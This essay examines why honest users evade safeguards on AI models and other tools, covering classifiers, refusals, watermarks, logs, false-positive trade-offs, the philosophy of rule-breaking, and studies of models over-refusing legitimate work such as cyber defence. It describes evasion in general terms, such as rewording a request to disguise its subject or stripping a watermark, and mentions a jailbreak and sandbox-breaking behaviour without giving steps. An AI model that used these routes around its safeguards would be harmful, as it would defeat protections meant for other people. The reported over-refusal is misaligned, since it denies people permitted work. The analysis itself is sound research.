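# When honest users have reasons to evade safety mechanisms

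## What safeguards do, and the argument about evading them

A safeguard is any mechanism that blocks, marks or records the use of a tool to prevent harm or enforce a rule. The copy lock on an e-book is a safeguard, and so is the filter that stops a chatbot from writing malware. Honest evasion means getting round a safeguard for a purpose that does not cause the harm it exists to prevent, as when a security engineer rewords a question so that a chatbot will help her repair her employer's software. Malicious evasion means getting round a safeguard to cause that harm.

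An engineer who evades a safeguard for honest reasons may look much like a criminal to an observer. The usual worry is that honest evaders help malicious ones by making them harder to identify and by weakening everyone's habit of respecting safeguards. Whether they do depends first on how safeguards affect the people who encounter them.

### Four kinds of safeguard

A filter checks what goes into a tool, or what comes out, and stops whatever breaks a rule. In AI products the filter is often a classifier, a smaller automated system that sorts requests or outputs into allowed and blocked. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers monitor exchanges with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model and stop the answer when a request looks like part of a cyberattack. A programmer who is only debugging her own code can set one off. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models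 in your conversation with Fable models*, she will usually see a notice and get her answer from a less capable model. She can edit the message and retry, or report the mistake. If the weaker model blocks her too and her work is defensive, she can apply to a verification programme. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so she may be blocked because of text she didn't write and not know why.

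She at least knows that something happened, but when Fable 5 came out, users could not see its safeguards against certain work on building advanced language models. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

A refusal comes from the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. One of their prompts asked for guidance on creating a website for "debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech". Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, replied that it could not create such a site and offered to help with something else. A refusal like this leaves the user to accept it or explain her request better.

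Users often cannot tell whether a model refused their request or a classifier blocked it, and researchers have trouble too. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. Of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code. The team took this as a sign that the refusals came from a few fixed templates somewhere between the user and the model, with little case-by-case reasoning by the model.

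Watermarks and provenance marks leave evidence of where a text or image came from, but they don't block anything. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method for text. A language model often has several equally good next words and uses a random number to choose among them. The watermark replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it, with more certainty for longer texts. Image files get a signed note in their metadata instead. Anthropic adopted both to comply with European Union law, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of every model it launches in the EU from 2 August 2026.

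Press releases are an everyday example. Axios, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), warned that communications staff who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a human draft could stamp it with an AI signature. Anthropic's account supports this worry for translation, where Claude chooses every word, but less so for proofreading, where a few corrected commas may leave too little to detect. No one can tell from the mark whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. The watermark therefore requires no extra work from the user, but it can harm her later if a client or an editor checks the text and wrongly concludes that Claude wrote it.

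Logs record how a model is used so that someone can look for abuse afterwards. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of how businesses use its models. These may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, and by default OpenAI holds them for up to 30 days. If a shop uses such a model for customer service, a customer's complaint about a late parcel may stay in the log for a month. Businesses can ask OpenAI to exclude their content, subject to its approval.

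Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the same 30-day retention period for the company's most capable models. Since June 2026, this has applied even to many organisations whose data Anthropic previously did not keep. The stated reason is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Honest users whose requests are logged have to trust whoever keeps the logs.

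### Two kinds of mistake

A safeguard that sorts uses into harmless and harmful can produce a false positive, by blocking or flagging a harmless use, or a false negative, by letting a harmful one through. Most classifiers score each request for how harmful it looks, and the designer picks a threshold above which the system blocks. Because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

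Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. The figures below are hypothetical, but any classifier whose scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap behaves this way.

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through (false negatives) | Harmless, blocked (false positives) | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 8 | 5 | 975 |
| Middle | 16 | 4 | 30 | 950 |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 98 | 882 |

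As the threshold is lowered, the safeguard blocks more requests from honest users for each additional harmful request it stops. Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops four more harmful requests and blocks 25 more harmless ones, or about six for each harmful one stopped. Lowering it again stops three more harmful requests and blocks another 68 harmless ones, or about 23 for each.

The low setting blocks only a tenth of the harmless requests, but because these outnumber harmful requests by 49 to one, they make up 98 of the 117 requests it blocks. Where real misuse is rare, then, most of the people a strict safeguard blocks will be honest, and they have a reason to look for a way around it.

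The choice of denominator matters just as much with real figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals on Facebook and Instagram at fewer than one in every 1,000 posts, but at about one in ten of the posts removed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the wrongful share of removals slightly lower in the first half of 2026, at 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram.

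Meta also announced in January 2025 that it would loosen its enforcement thresholds. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals (quoted by Index on Censorship). According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Bullying also rose slightly, and most other categories stayed level. The trade-off looks good, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the looser thresholds, because Meta also switched off faulty systems, gave some classifiers better signals and added layers of review.

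Anthropic tightened its safeguards in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past those on Fable 5. The US government had responded to the finding with export controls that led the company to suspend the model for all users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. The safety margin, meaning the probably harmless requests that a designer blocks on purpose, was already wide.

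The trade-off applies when a designer adjusts the threshold of a single system. A better system can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first check that takes little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check instead of refusing them. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate 87% lower than its predecessor's, and it resisted attacks better. In August 2026, Anthropic also changed which requests Fable 5's biology classifier blocks so that more harmless ones pass.

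Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. Across their 21 models, Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts but complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. The harmful-compliance figures are less reliable because the two AI judges that graded those answers often disagreed, but a high refusal rate is still poor evidence of safety.

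Better classifiers cannot fully solve the problem of dual use, where the same knowledge or task serves both harmless and harmful ends. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own systems, needs the same help as a criminal hacker. Anthropic says the legitimate work differs in its context, meaning who is doing it and under what authorisation. The text of a request may include neither. Anthropic therefore expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

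### What evasion looks like

In general terms, people evade safeguards by rewording a request, removing a mark, hiding who they are or changing tools.

Rewording is the natural response to a filter or a refusal, and there is no sharp line between it and ordinary use. Anthropic tells blocked users on its help page that editing the previous message before retrying "often helps". Designers hope users will clarify ambiguous questions, but rewording a question to disguise its subject is evasion. Users can defeat a watermark or a provenance label by removing it, and Anthropic concedes that editing can do this to some extent. Users who hide their identity defeat at least the part of a log that could be traced to them.

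Switching tools takes no skill. Weidener and colleagues found that refusal rates on identical biology prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the 19 models, so a scientist refused by one model can often take the same prompt to another without deceiving anyone. But if the second tool has weaker safeguards or none, the first designer's caution has only moved her elsewhere, an effect known as displacement.

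### The argument in four premises

The worry about honest evasion, together with the hope that designers can do something about it, comes to this:

1. Many of the people who evade safeguards are honest.
2. Their evasion gives malicious evaders cover, the protection that comes from many honest users doing the same thing, saying the same thing or sharing the same tools.
3. Their evasion erodes norms, in that people become less willing to respect safeguards when evasion is common or seems justified.
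4. Designers can therefore gain safety by changing how they treat honest users.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) provides some evidence that people who evade safeguards are honest. In its 2024 survey of British adults, over a quarter of weekly chatbot users had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused. They cited fun, curiosity about its limits and the wish for particular information about equally often. But few people would admit to a crime in a five-minute questionnaire, and "information" could cover almost anything. The premise that most evaders are honest would be false if evidence other than self-reports, such as a review of logged attempts, showed that most of them wanted something harmful. People and attempts should also be counted separately, because one attacker can make hundreds of attempts,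 so honest users could be most of the evaders but account for few of the attempts.

Honest evaders give malicious ones cover only if their presence makes the malicious ones harder to find or stop. That premise could fail, because defenders may be able to pick out malicious evaders just as well when honest ones are present. The campaigns that Anthropic hopes to detect with its logs, such as state-sponsored espionage, show up as patterns over many requests, and a curious person's one-off attempt need not resemble them. Honest evaders might even reduce cover by finding weaknesses first and reporting them. The Amazon researchers' report led to the closing of the route they had found, and Anthropic now invites outside researchers to report others.

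With norms, it is hard to tell cause from effect. Meta's *False Positive Volume* says that wrongful enforcement "can erode trust and create frustration". If so, a safeguard that wrongly blocks people may itself reduce their respect for its designer, and evasion would be a symptom of that loss. For the premise to hold, evasion itself must do some of the damage, either by making people who get round one mistaken block respect other safeguards less, or by changing the behaviour of people who see them do it.

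The conclusion can still hold if either the premise about cover or the one about norm erosion is false, since each describes a separate way for honest evasion to do harm. If both are false, reducing false positives would still help users, but the argument would give no reason to expect it to improve safety. The conclusion also depends on a further premise, that designers can reduce honest evasion without helping malicious evaders by as much. That premise would be false if honest users kept evading safeguards however well they were treated, and two of the three motives that Grosse and Ebert recorded, fun and curiosity, have little to do with mistaken blocks. It would also be false if every concession to honest users were equally available to anyone who could pass as honest.

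## When evasion counts as honest

An evader counts as honest here if her purpose would not cause the harm that the safeguard exists to prevent. This is true even if she lied, caused some other harm or was wrong to evade the safeguard. For example, a nurse who lies to a chatbot so that it will check a patient's dosage is an honest evader in this sense.

The harm must be defined separately from the rule. Otherwise a company could call any breach of its rules a harm, and no evasion would count as honest. If an e-book publisher defines the harm as copying, every backup copy counts as malicious, but if it defines the harm as lost sales, a backup that the buyer keeps to herself usually doesn't.

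The definition also applies to each safeguard separately. Suppose a student gets past a filter on drug information so that a chatbot will write his pharmacology essay. He is cheating on his course, but his evasion is honest with respect to the drug filter because he poisons no one. The filter's designer needs this label, even though it sounds too kind, because stopping the student would not make anyone safer from drugs.

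Sincerity alone does not make evasion honest. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write a self-spreading program as a joke, expecting no damage, and the program causes a lot. Her evasion isn't malicious, because she didn't intend harm, but it isn't honest either, because the program she asked for caused the harm. Researchers who survey users about their intentions will tend to count such evasion as honest.

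### Missing facts and disputed rules

Some honest evaders do what the designer would have allowed if she had known the facts, like the programmer who rewords a request because her debugging set off Anthropic's classifier. Aristotle explains why general rules produce such cases in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A lawmaker has to write general rules that hold for most cases, knowing that they will fail in others. When a rule fails, Aristotle thinks it right to correct it "just as the lawgiver himself would do if he were present".

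But an evader who appeals to this principle is judging her own case. Unlike Aristotle's equitable person, who takes less than the law allows him, the programmer takes more than the rule allows. She may be right about what the designer would say, but she has a motive to think so.

Other honest evaders disagree with the rule itself. A publisher may forbid all copying even though it knows that some buyers only want a backup. A case is of this kind if the designer would still say no after learning every fact about it.

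The two kinds of case need different remedies. The programmer already accepts the designer's rule and its aim, so better information solves the problem, whether it comes from a more accurate classifier, an appeal or an identity check. The e-book buyer could prove her identity and her purchase and still not get her backup. The publisher has to change the rule, persuade her that it is fair, or leave the matter to a court or a legislature.

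A designer who would approve of a particular use may still be right not to permit it in general. In *The Gap*, an article on the philosophy of law, Alexander (1991) argues that what a person has reason to do can differ from what rule-makers have reason to require of her. An exception may be correct in her case but still make the rule worse, because too many people would misapply the exception.

The hypothetical classifier described earlier shows how this can happen. At its strictest setting it blocked 98 harmless requests and 19 harmful ones. Suppose the designer then lets through anyone who states a harmless purpose. All 98 honest users state one, and so do 15 of the 19 attackers. If one harmful use does more damage than blocking six or seven harmless ones, the designer does better without the exception, even though all 98 honest users would have been right to claim it.

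The designer also can't solve this problem by writing the exception in general terms. Alexander points out that a rule telling people to obey unless they had better reasons not to would leave everyone to their own judgement and hardly be a rule. The authority could punish everyone who breaks a good rule for good reasons, or publish a strict rule and quietly let them off. Alexander considers the situation unstable, because people find it hard to punish someone who they agree acted correctly.

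In *Between Legality and Anarchy*, a comment on another of Alexander's essays, de Almeida Ribeiro (2018) accepts that the problem is real but thinks it is manageable. It probably is for an AI company, which can keep blocking a kind of request without punishing the people who get round the block, and which loses little by leaving a harmless user's account open. But if everyone knew about this leniency, it would work as an exception, and attackers would claim it too.

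### Testing, carelessness and workarounds

When a company hires a tester to attack its own filter, she gets around a safeguard for a harmless purpose, so the current definition would include her. It shouldn't, because she has the designer's permission and shows the safeguard no disrespect. Honest evasion therefore has to mean evasion without permission. If she then attacks a system that her contract doesn't cover, she becomes an evader, even if her report is useful.

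Evasion is also deliberate. An employee who forgets to switch on a log leaves the same gap in the record as one who avoids being logged, but a reminder or an automatic setting will help with only the forgetful one.

Designers sometimes mistake deliberate workarounds for carelessness. In *Science of Human Circumvention of Security*, Xie, Blythe and colleagues (2015) list several false assumptions that designers make, including that circumvention is uncommon, that only outsiders do it, and that it reflects laziness or poor training. In their view, well-intentioned people circumvent security continually. Jim Blythe, Ross Koppel and Sean Smith had already made this point in the title of a 2013 article, *Circumvention of Security: Good Users Do Bad Things*.

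Suppose a nurse shares a password so that a colleague can open a patient's record in time. The evasion is honest because the colleague is entitled to see the record. The hospital is partly responsible, since it wants both fast treatment and strict passwords and has left the nurse to choose between them. But the access log now shows the wrong name, so an inquiry into a medication error could blame the wrong person.

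Punishing the nurse would not remove the conflict that led her to share the password. *Beyond Pleading With or Restricting Users to Achieve Cyber Security Goals*, from the same research group, argues that employers need to learn why people circumvent a rule and how they understand the rule.

### Why most evasion is not civil disobedience

People who dispute a rule sometimes compare themselves to protesters. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice*, defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious political act against the law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. People who practice it act openly, give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which helps convince the majority that they are sincere. They appeal to shared principles of justice and cannot rely on self-interest alone.

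Most evasion of safeguards is secret, because a disguised request works only if the filter fails to recognise it. Most evaders also just want an answer and aren't trying to send anyone a message. Rawls has a closer category, "conscientious evasion", for people who secretly break a law on grounds of conscience, such as those who defied fugitive slave laws covertly. It doesn't fit someone who wants a chatbot to finish a joke, but it might fit a therapist who avoids logging because she thinks it wrong to let a company store what her patients tell her.

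Later philosophers have questioned how much openness civil disobedience requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* distinguishes five things "public" can mean: acting openly, giving one's name, warning the authorities, taking responsibility and appealing to shared principles. Critics point out that requiring a warning lets the authorities stop the protest before it starts. Some philosophers accept secret acts if the person takes responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about mass surveillance by the US government.

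Others keep the stricter definition but deny that it determines which acts are justified. The philosopher Candice Delmas classifies covert acts as uncivil but leaves open whether they are right. Edyvane and Kulenovic's *Disruptive Disobedience* proposes a separate concept for anonymous and covert disruption, such as politically motivated hacking. HistPhil's *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021) adds that research on how violent protest alienates the public cannot be assumed to apply to acts that are secret but nonviolent.

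A user who gets past a filter comes closer to civil disobedience if she then tells the designer, under her own name, what she did and why. Her report also gives the designer a chance to reconsider the rule. But Rawls's account of civil disobedience concerns laws passed by a nearly just democracy, and users don't vote on a chatbot's filter. They have less of a duty to obey the filter than to obey a law, but they can also leave a chatbot more easily than a country.

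### The ethics of obfuscation

Work on privacy offers a defence of people who resist in secret. In *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, Brunton and Nissenbaum (2011) start from the observation that people can't practically refuse to have their data collected. One response is obfuscation, producing misleading or ambiguous data to confuse whoever is collecting it. TrackMeNot, a tool that Nissenbaum helped develop, hides a person's real web searches among automatically generated fake ones. Brunton and Nissenbaum's later book, *Obfuscation: A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest* (2015), answers several objections to such tools, and most of these objections apply to evasion more widely.

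One charge against obfuscation is that it is dishonest, since a fake search is a kind of lie. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that most people condone lying for a good enough reason, such as preventing serious harm. But they think the means must also be proportionate, and that an obfuscator should check whether another method would achieve the same end with less moral harm. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), a critical review of their book, Neil Chilson wishes they had asked whether all obfuscation is lying, because sending a false signal seems different from sending a true but misleading one. The same distinction applies when chatbot users choose between inventing a job and leaving out a detail.

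Critics also called TrackMeNot wasteful because its searches use network capacity and search engines' computing power. Brunton and Nissenbaum answer that nobody complains of waste when someone types a frivolous search by hand. They think the critics assume that the company's preferences outrank the user's. They accept that volume matters and that flooding a system until it fails would need a very strong justification. Chilson objects that the owner of a resource normally decides what counts as wasting it. The objection has some merit for chatbots, where every answer costs the company money, but a blocked user who gets one answer has used about as much computing power as any other customer.

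The charge of free riding is harder to answer. Obfuscators may push data collectors towards people who don't obfuscate, and they enjoy services funded by other people's data. Brunton and Nissenbaum ask whether the tool is freely available to everyone and whether those who don't use it are left no worse off. They see no wrong if both are true, and the tool may still be excusable if only one is. A secret tool that leaves others worse off is the hardest to defend, although even then they would put much of the blame on the data collector.

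Chilson thinks they should have asked what happens if everyone free rides, since a service that nobody pays for may disappear. The availability test also doesn't work for safeguards against misuse. Making TrackMeNot available to everyone is fairer to people who would otherwise be exposed, but publishing a way past a weapons filter would give it to the people the filter is meant to stop.

The purpose of the data also matters. Brunton and Nissenbaum hold that spoiling a dataset is wrong only if its integrity matters more than what the obfuscator is protecting. They put a heavier burden on someone who corrupts a public health database, and suggest less tolerance for obfuscation where the data serve airport security. By that standard, hiding from an AI company's abuse log needs a better reason than hiding from an advertiser, because the log helps protect other people from attacks.

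Brunton and Nissenbaum base much of their argument on unequal power, since individuals rarely know what companies do with their data and have little say in the terms. They borrow Rawls's principle that a just society should make the worst outcome as good as possible, and conclude that the weaker side may obfuscate even if this does the stronger side some harm. Chilson replies that famous and powerful people may gain more from obfuscation, because obscurity already protects ordinary people. The argument is also weaker for chatbots, because a scientist refused by one model can often use another, whereas few people can give up their phones and bank cards.

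Obfuscation also does not change the underlying data practices. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a Yale Law Journal review of the book, considers obfuscation at most second-best to rules and design that make data collection safe to begin with. Likewise, a user who gets past a bad safeguard solves her own problem but leaves the safeguard blocking everyone else.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a novelist needs a gory murder scene and a chatbot's violence filter stops her. If the filter exists to keep gore away from people who don't want it, her request does no such harm, and the designer of a tool for adults would probably allow it. If the tool is for children and its maker bans gore, she is disputing the rule or using the wrong tool. Either way, a description of a wound injures nobody, and her good intent is nearly enough. That changes if the plot depends on a poison and she asks for a recipe that works.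 She still wants it for a novel, but the story doesn't need a working recipe, and her readers could use one to make the poison.

An engineer may attack her own product, but owning it doesn't give her the authority to bypass a chatbot's filter to obtain the attack, because that filter is another company's safeguard. The chatbot company might well approve if it could confirm the facts, so better information could prevent this kind of evasion. The side effects depend on what else the attack works against. If the flaw is in a component that a thousand other firms use, she now has a working attack on all of them, and it could leak despite her good intent. She owes it to those firms to store the attack securely and promptly report the flaw to whoever maintains the component.

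The buyer who copies an e-book in case her reader breaks has a good answer to Chilson's question about what would happen if everyone did the same. If every buyer made and kept one copy, publishers would lose only the sale of replacements. A publisher may claim a right to those sales, but Brunton and Nissenbaum would say that it can't establish that right just by writing it into its terms. Whether the law permits the copy is a separate question. Morally, good intent is enough as long as she keeps the copy to herself. If she shares it with friends, she causes the harm the lock is meant to prevent, and she may start sharing without ever deciding to.

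Finally, suppose a curious user finds a way past a filter on weapons information, uses it to ask something harmless and posts the method online. His evasion was honest, but posting the method is a separate act, and people who want weapons may read the post. He can foresee that, so good intent is not enough. The openness Rawls asks of protesters would be dangerous here if it included sharing the method. The user can instead send the details to the designer and tell the public only that he got past the filter. If the designer ignores him, he has a better case for saying more, much as Rawls allows civil disobedience once ordinary appeals have failed, but he can still warn people that the safeguard doesn't work without explaining how to defeat it.

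## Harmless requests that get blocked

An honest user has the best excuse for evading a safeguard when it should not have blocked her request. Whether it should have depends on the reason for the block. A classifier may misread a request, for example by taking a programmer's crash report for part of an attack, and the designer would call that an error and want to fix it. A request may also fall inside the safety margin, in which case the classifier has worked as intended, even though the designer thinks the request is probably harmless. Sometimes the rule covers the work itself, as with Fable 5's block on penetration testing, which a more accurate classifier would not lift.

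A blocked user can rarely tell which of these happened, and published figures don't always separate them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's September update, defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to exclude the margin. In June, however, Anthropic had also counted its deliberate blocks as false positives.

### How the safety margin works

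Anthropic explains the margin with a diagram that orders cybersecurity requests from harmless to harmful. The requests in the middle are ambiguous: either a defender or an attacker might ask to find vulnerabilities in a program, for example. Anthropic wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block both the ambiguous and the harmful requests. With a perfect classifier, it could have started blocking exactly where the ambiguous requests begin.

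Classifiers misjudge some requests, and people can trick them. If a classifier's cutoff were exactly at the line between harmful and harmless requests, an ambiguous request that looked a little safer than it was would get through. Anthropic therefore moves the cutoff some way into the harmless side, so a request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass. The harmless requests this blocks make up the margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate users, but it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

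The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks. Someone who tricks the classifier a little gets an answer that was probably harmless anyway, and would have to trick it much more to get anything dangerous. Anthropic considers the technique that Amazon's researchers found a weak jailbreak, because it only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work and several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The classifier that now blocks the technique also blocks more harmless coding requests, so finding a way around the margin can lead to more blocked requests for other honest users, even if nobody uses it for harm.

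### Four categories of cybersecurity use

In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories and listed what belongs in each.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a vulnerability, security assessments of industrial control systems | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
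| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to an attack, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it; a block is probably a false positive |

Honest people work in all four categories. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as those for evading detection software. It prohibits them because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders and often appear in real attacks. Improving the classifier won't help a defender who needs one of these techniques, because the rule itself prohibits it.

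The boundary between the two dual-use categories, high risk and low risk, depends partly on other companies' models. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to help find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could find, but not those that only Fable 5 could. As rival models improve, the same request can move from high risk to low risk. A defender looking for flaws in her own code doesn't know how hard they will be to find, so she can't know which category her request falls into.

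Anthropic changed this rule in September 2026. Fable 5.1 may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of its coding tool to expect the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. The company attributes part of the drop to the new rule, so the 60% does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

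A test in the system card comes closer to measuring accuracy. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than the safeguards of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two less capable models. Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at cyberattacks. A company that keeps releasing more capable models may therefore keep widening the margin even as its classifiers improve.

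So far, blocks have mostly become less frequent. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. If this cybersecurity cut compounds with the earlier one, Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the two cuts on different mixes of products. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, the writing of exploits and most biology research.

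### Biology before and after August 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it left a wide safety margin in biology by blocking almost all queries on the subject and passing them to a weaker model.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from shortly after the launch, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them: all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The safeguards blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

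The author calls the biology blocks a "mis-fire" and stresses that high-school biology fared worse than virology. With only 15 questions in each subject, a difference of four could easily be chance. By Anthropic's account, the classifier was working as intended, because the company had decided to block nearly everything in the field. A teacher who reworded the giraffe question until it got through would have been evading a deliberate block, even though nobody at Anthropic thought her question was dangerous.

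On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks, in which Fable 5 is switched to a weaker model, by about 85% in its tests. Its staff had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier blocks, describing harmless uses in detail and consulting experts inside and outside the company. They then used those rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

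Most of the blocks at launch could therefore have been avoided with about two months' work. It is harder to judge whether the update reduced safety. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but that wording is much less precise than its figure for the fallbacks.

Professional biologists gained less, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The difficulty is dual use. Researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's answer for these scientists is a verification programme, which depends on who is asking.

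### How often harmless requests get blocked

At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a safeguard. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower. But an average over all sessions doesn't show how unevenly the blocks fell. Most people never ask about biology or hacking, while a biology student might have been blocked every time she used the model.

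Outside testers found much higher rates because they asked harder and more scientific questions. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects several of their results.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All user sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general test of capability | About 8% |
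| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| The unsigned test | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

None of these results measures the false-positive rate for ordinary use. Some of the testers' questions may have been dual-use ones that Anthropic meant to block, and all the results date from before the August update. They do show how much blocking can reduce a model's usefulness. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The lower figure is relevant to developers who use the model through Anthropic's API, because they get an outright refusal unless they have turned on the fallback.

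The model itself refuses far fewer requests than the classifiers around it block. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, very rarely refused harmless prompts in tests on topics such as user wellbeing and political bias. Training can still shift the balance between refusing harmless requests and complying with malicious ones. When Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

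Researchers have only recently begun to measure compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones together. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, checks whether models refuse harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score well. OR-Bench, from the same year, measures only over-refusal. FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark on national security and public safety, covers both. Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates are a poor indicator of safety, so a benchmark needs both measures.

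### Defenders who sound like attackers

Most of these benchmarks use prompts that researchers wrote. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 2,390 real conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students had permission for what they were doing, so the paper counts every refusal as a mistake.

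The conversations involved three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The team searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm unable to". It counted outright refusals, deflections and deliberately vague advice together, and found 291, or 12.2% of the answers. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama.

The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Defenders can hardly avoid these words, because they have to discuss an attack to stop it. The models refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening (closing off weak points before an attack), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none about log analysis.

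Models refused students' requests more often when the prompt stated that the user had authorisation, for example by mentioning the competition or the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these prompts, against 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may lead the model to treat the request as sensitive, or that the model may have learned that attackers often invent such claims.

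They also reworded prompts to remove claims of authorisation, and the refusal rate for those prompts fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is the closest the study comes to an experiment, since most of its comparisons are correlations between prompts that may differ in other ways. For example, a student who writes "exploit" may also be asking for something riskier than a student who doesn't. But models can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the team doesn't report rerunning the original prompts, so chance may account for part of the fall.

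Some of the groups were also small. Judging from the published percentages, only about 120 prompts contained attack vocabulary, and only about ten of those also claimed authorisation. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both, is therefore based on about five refusals.

The phrase search also overcounted. In a check on 200 answers, it marked 50% as refusals, while three human readers marked 35%. The search marked only 12.2% of the full set as refusals, so the 200 answers can't have been typical, and the true rate remains uncertain. Each conversation was also a single exchange, which left out any follow-up in which a real user might have clarified the request.

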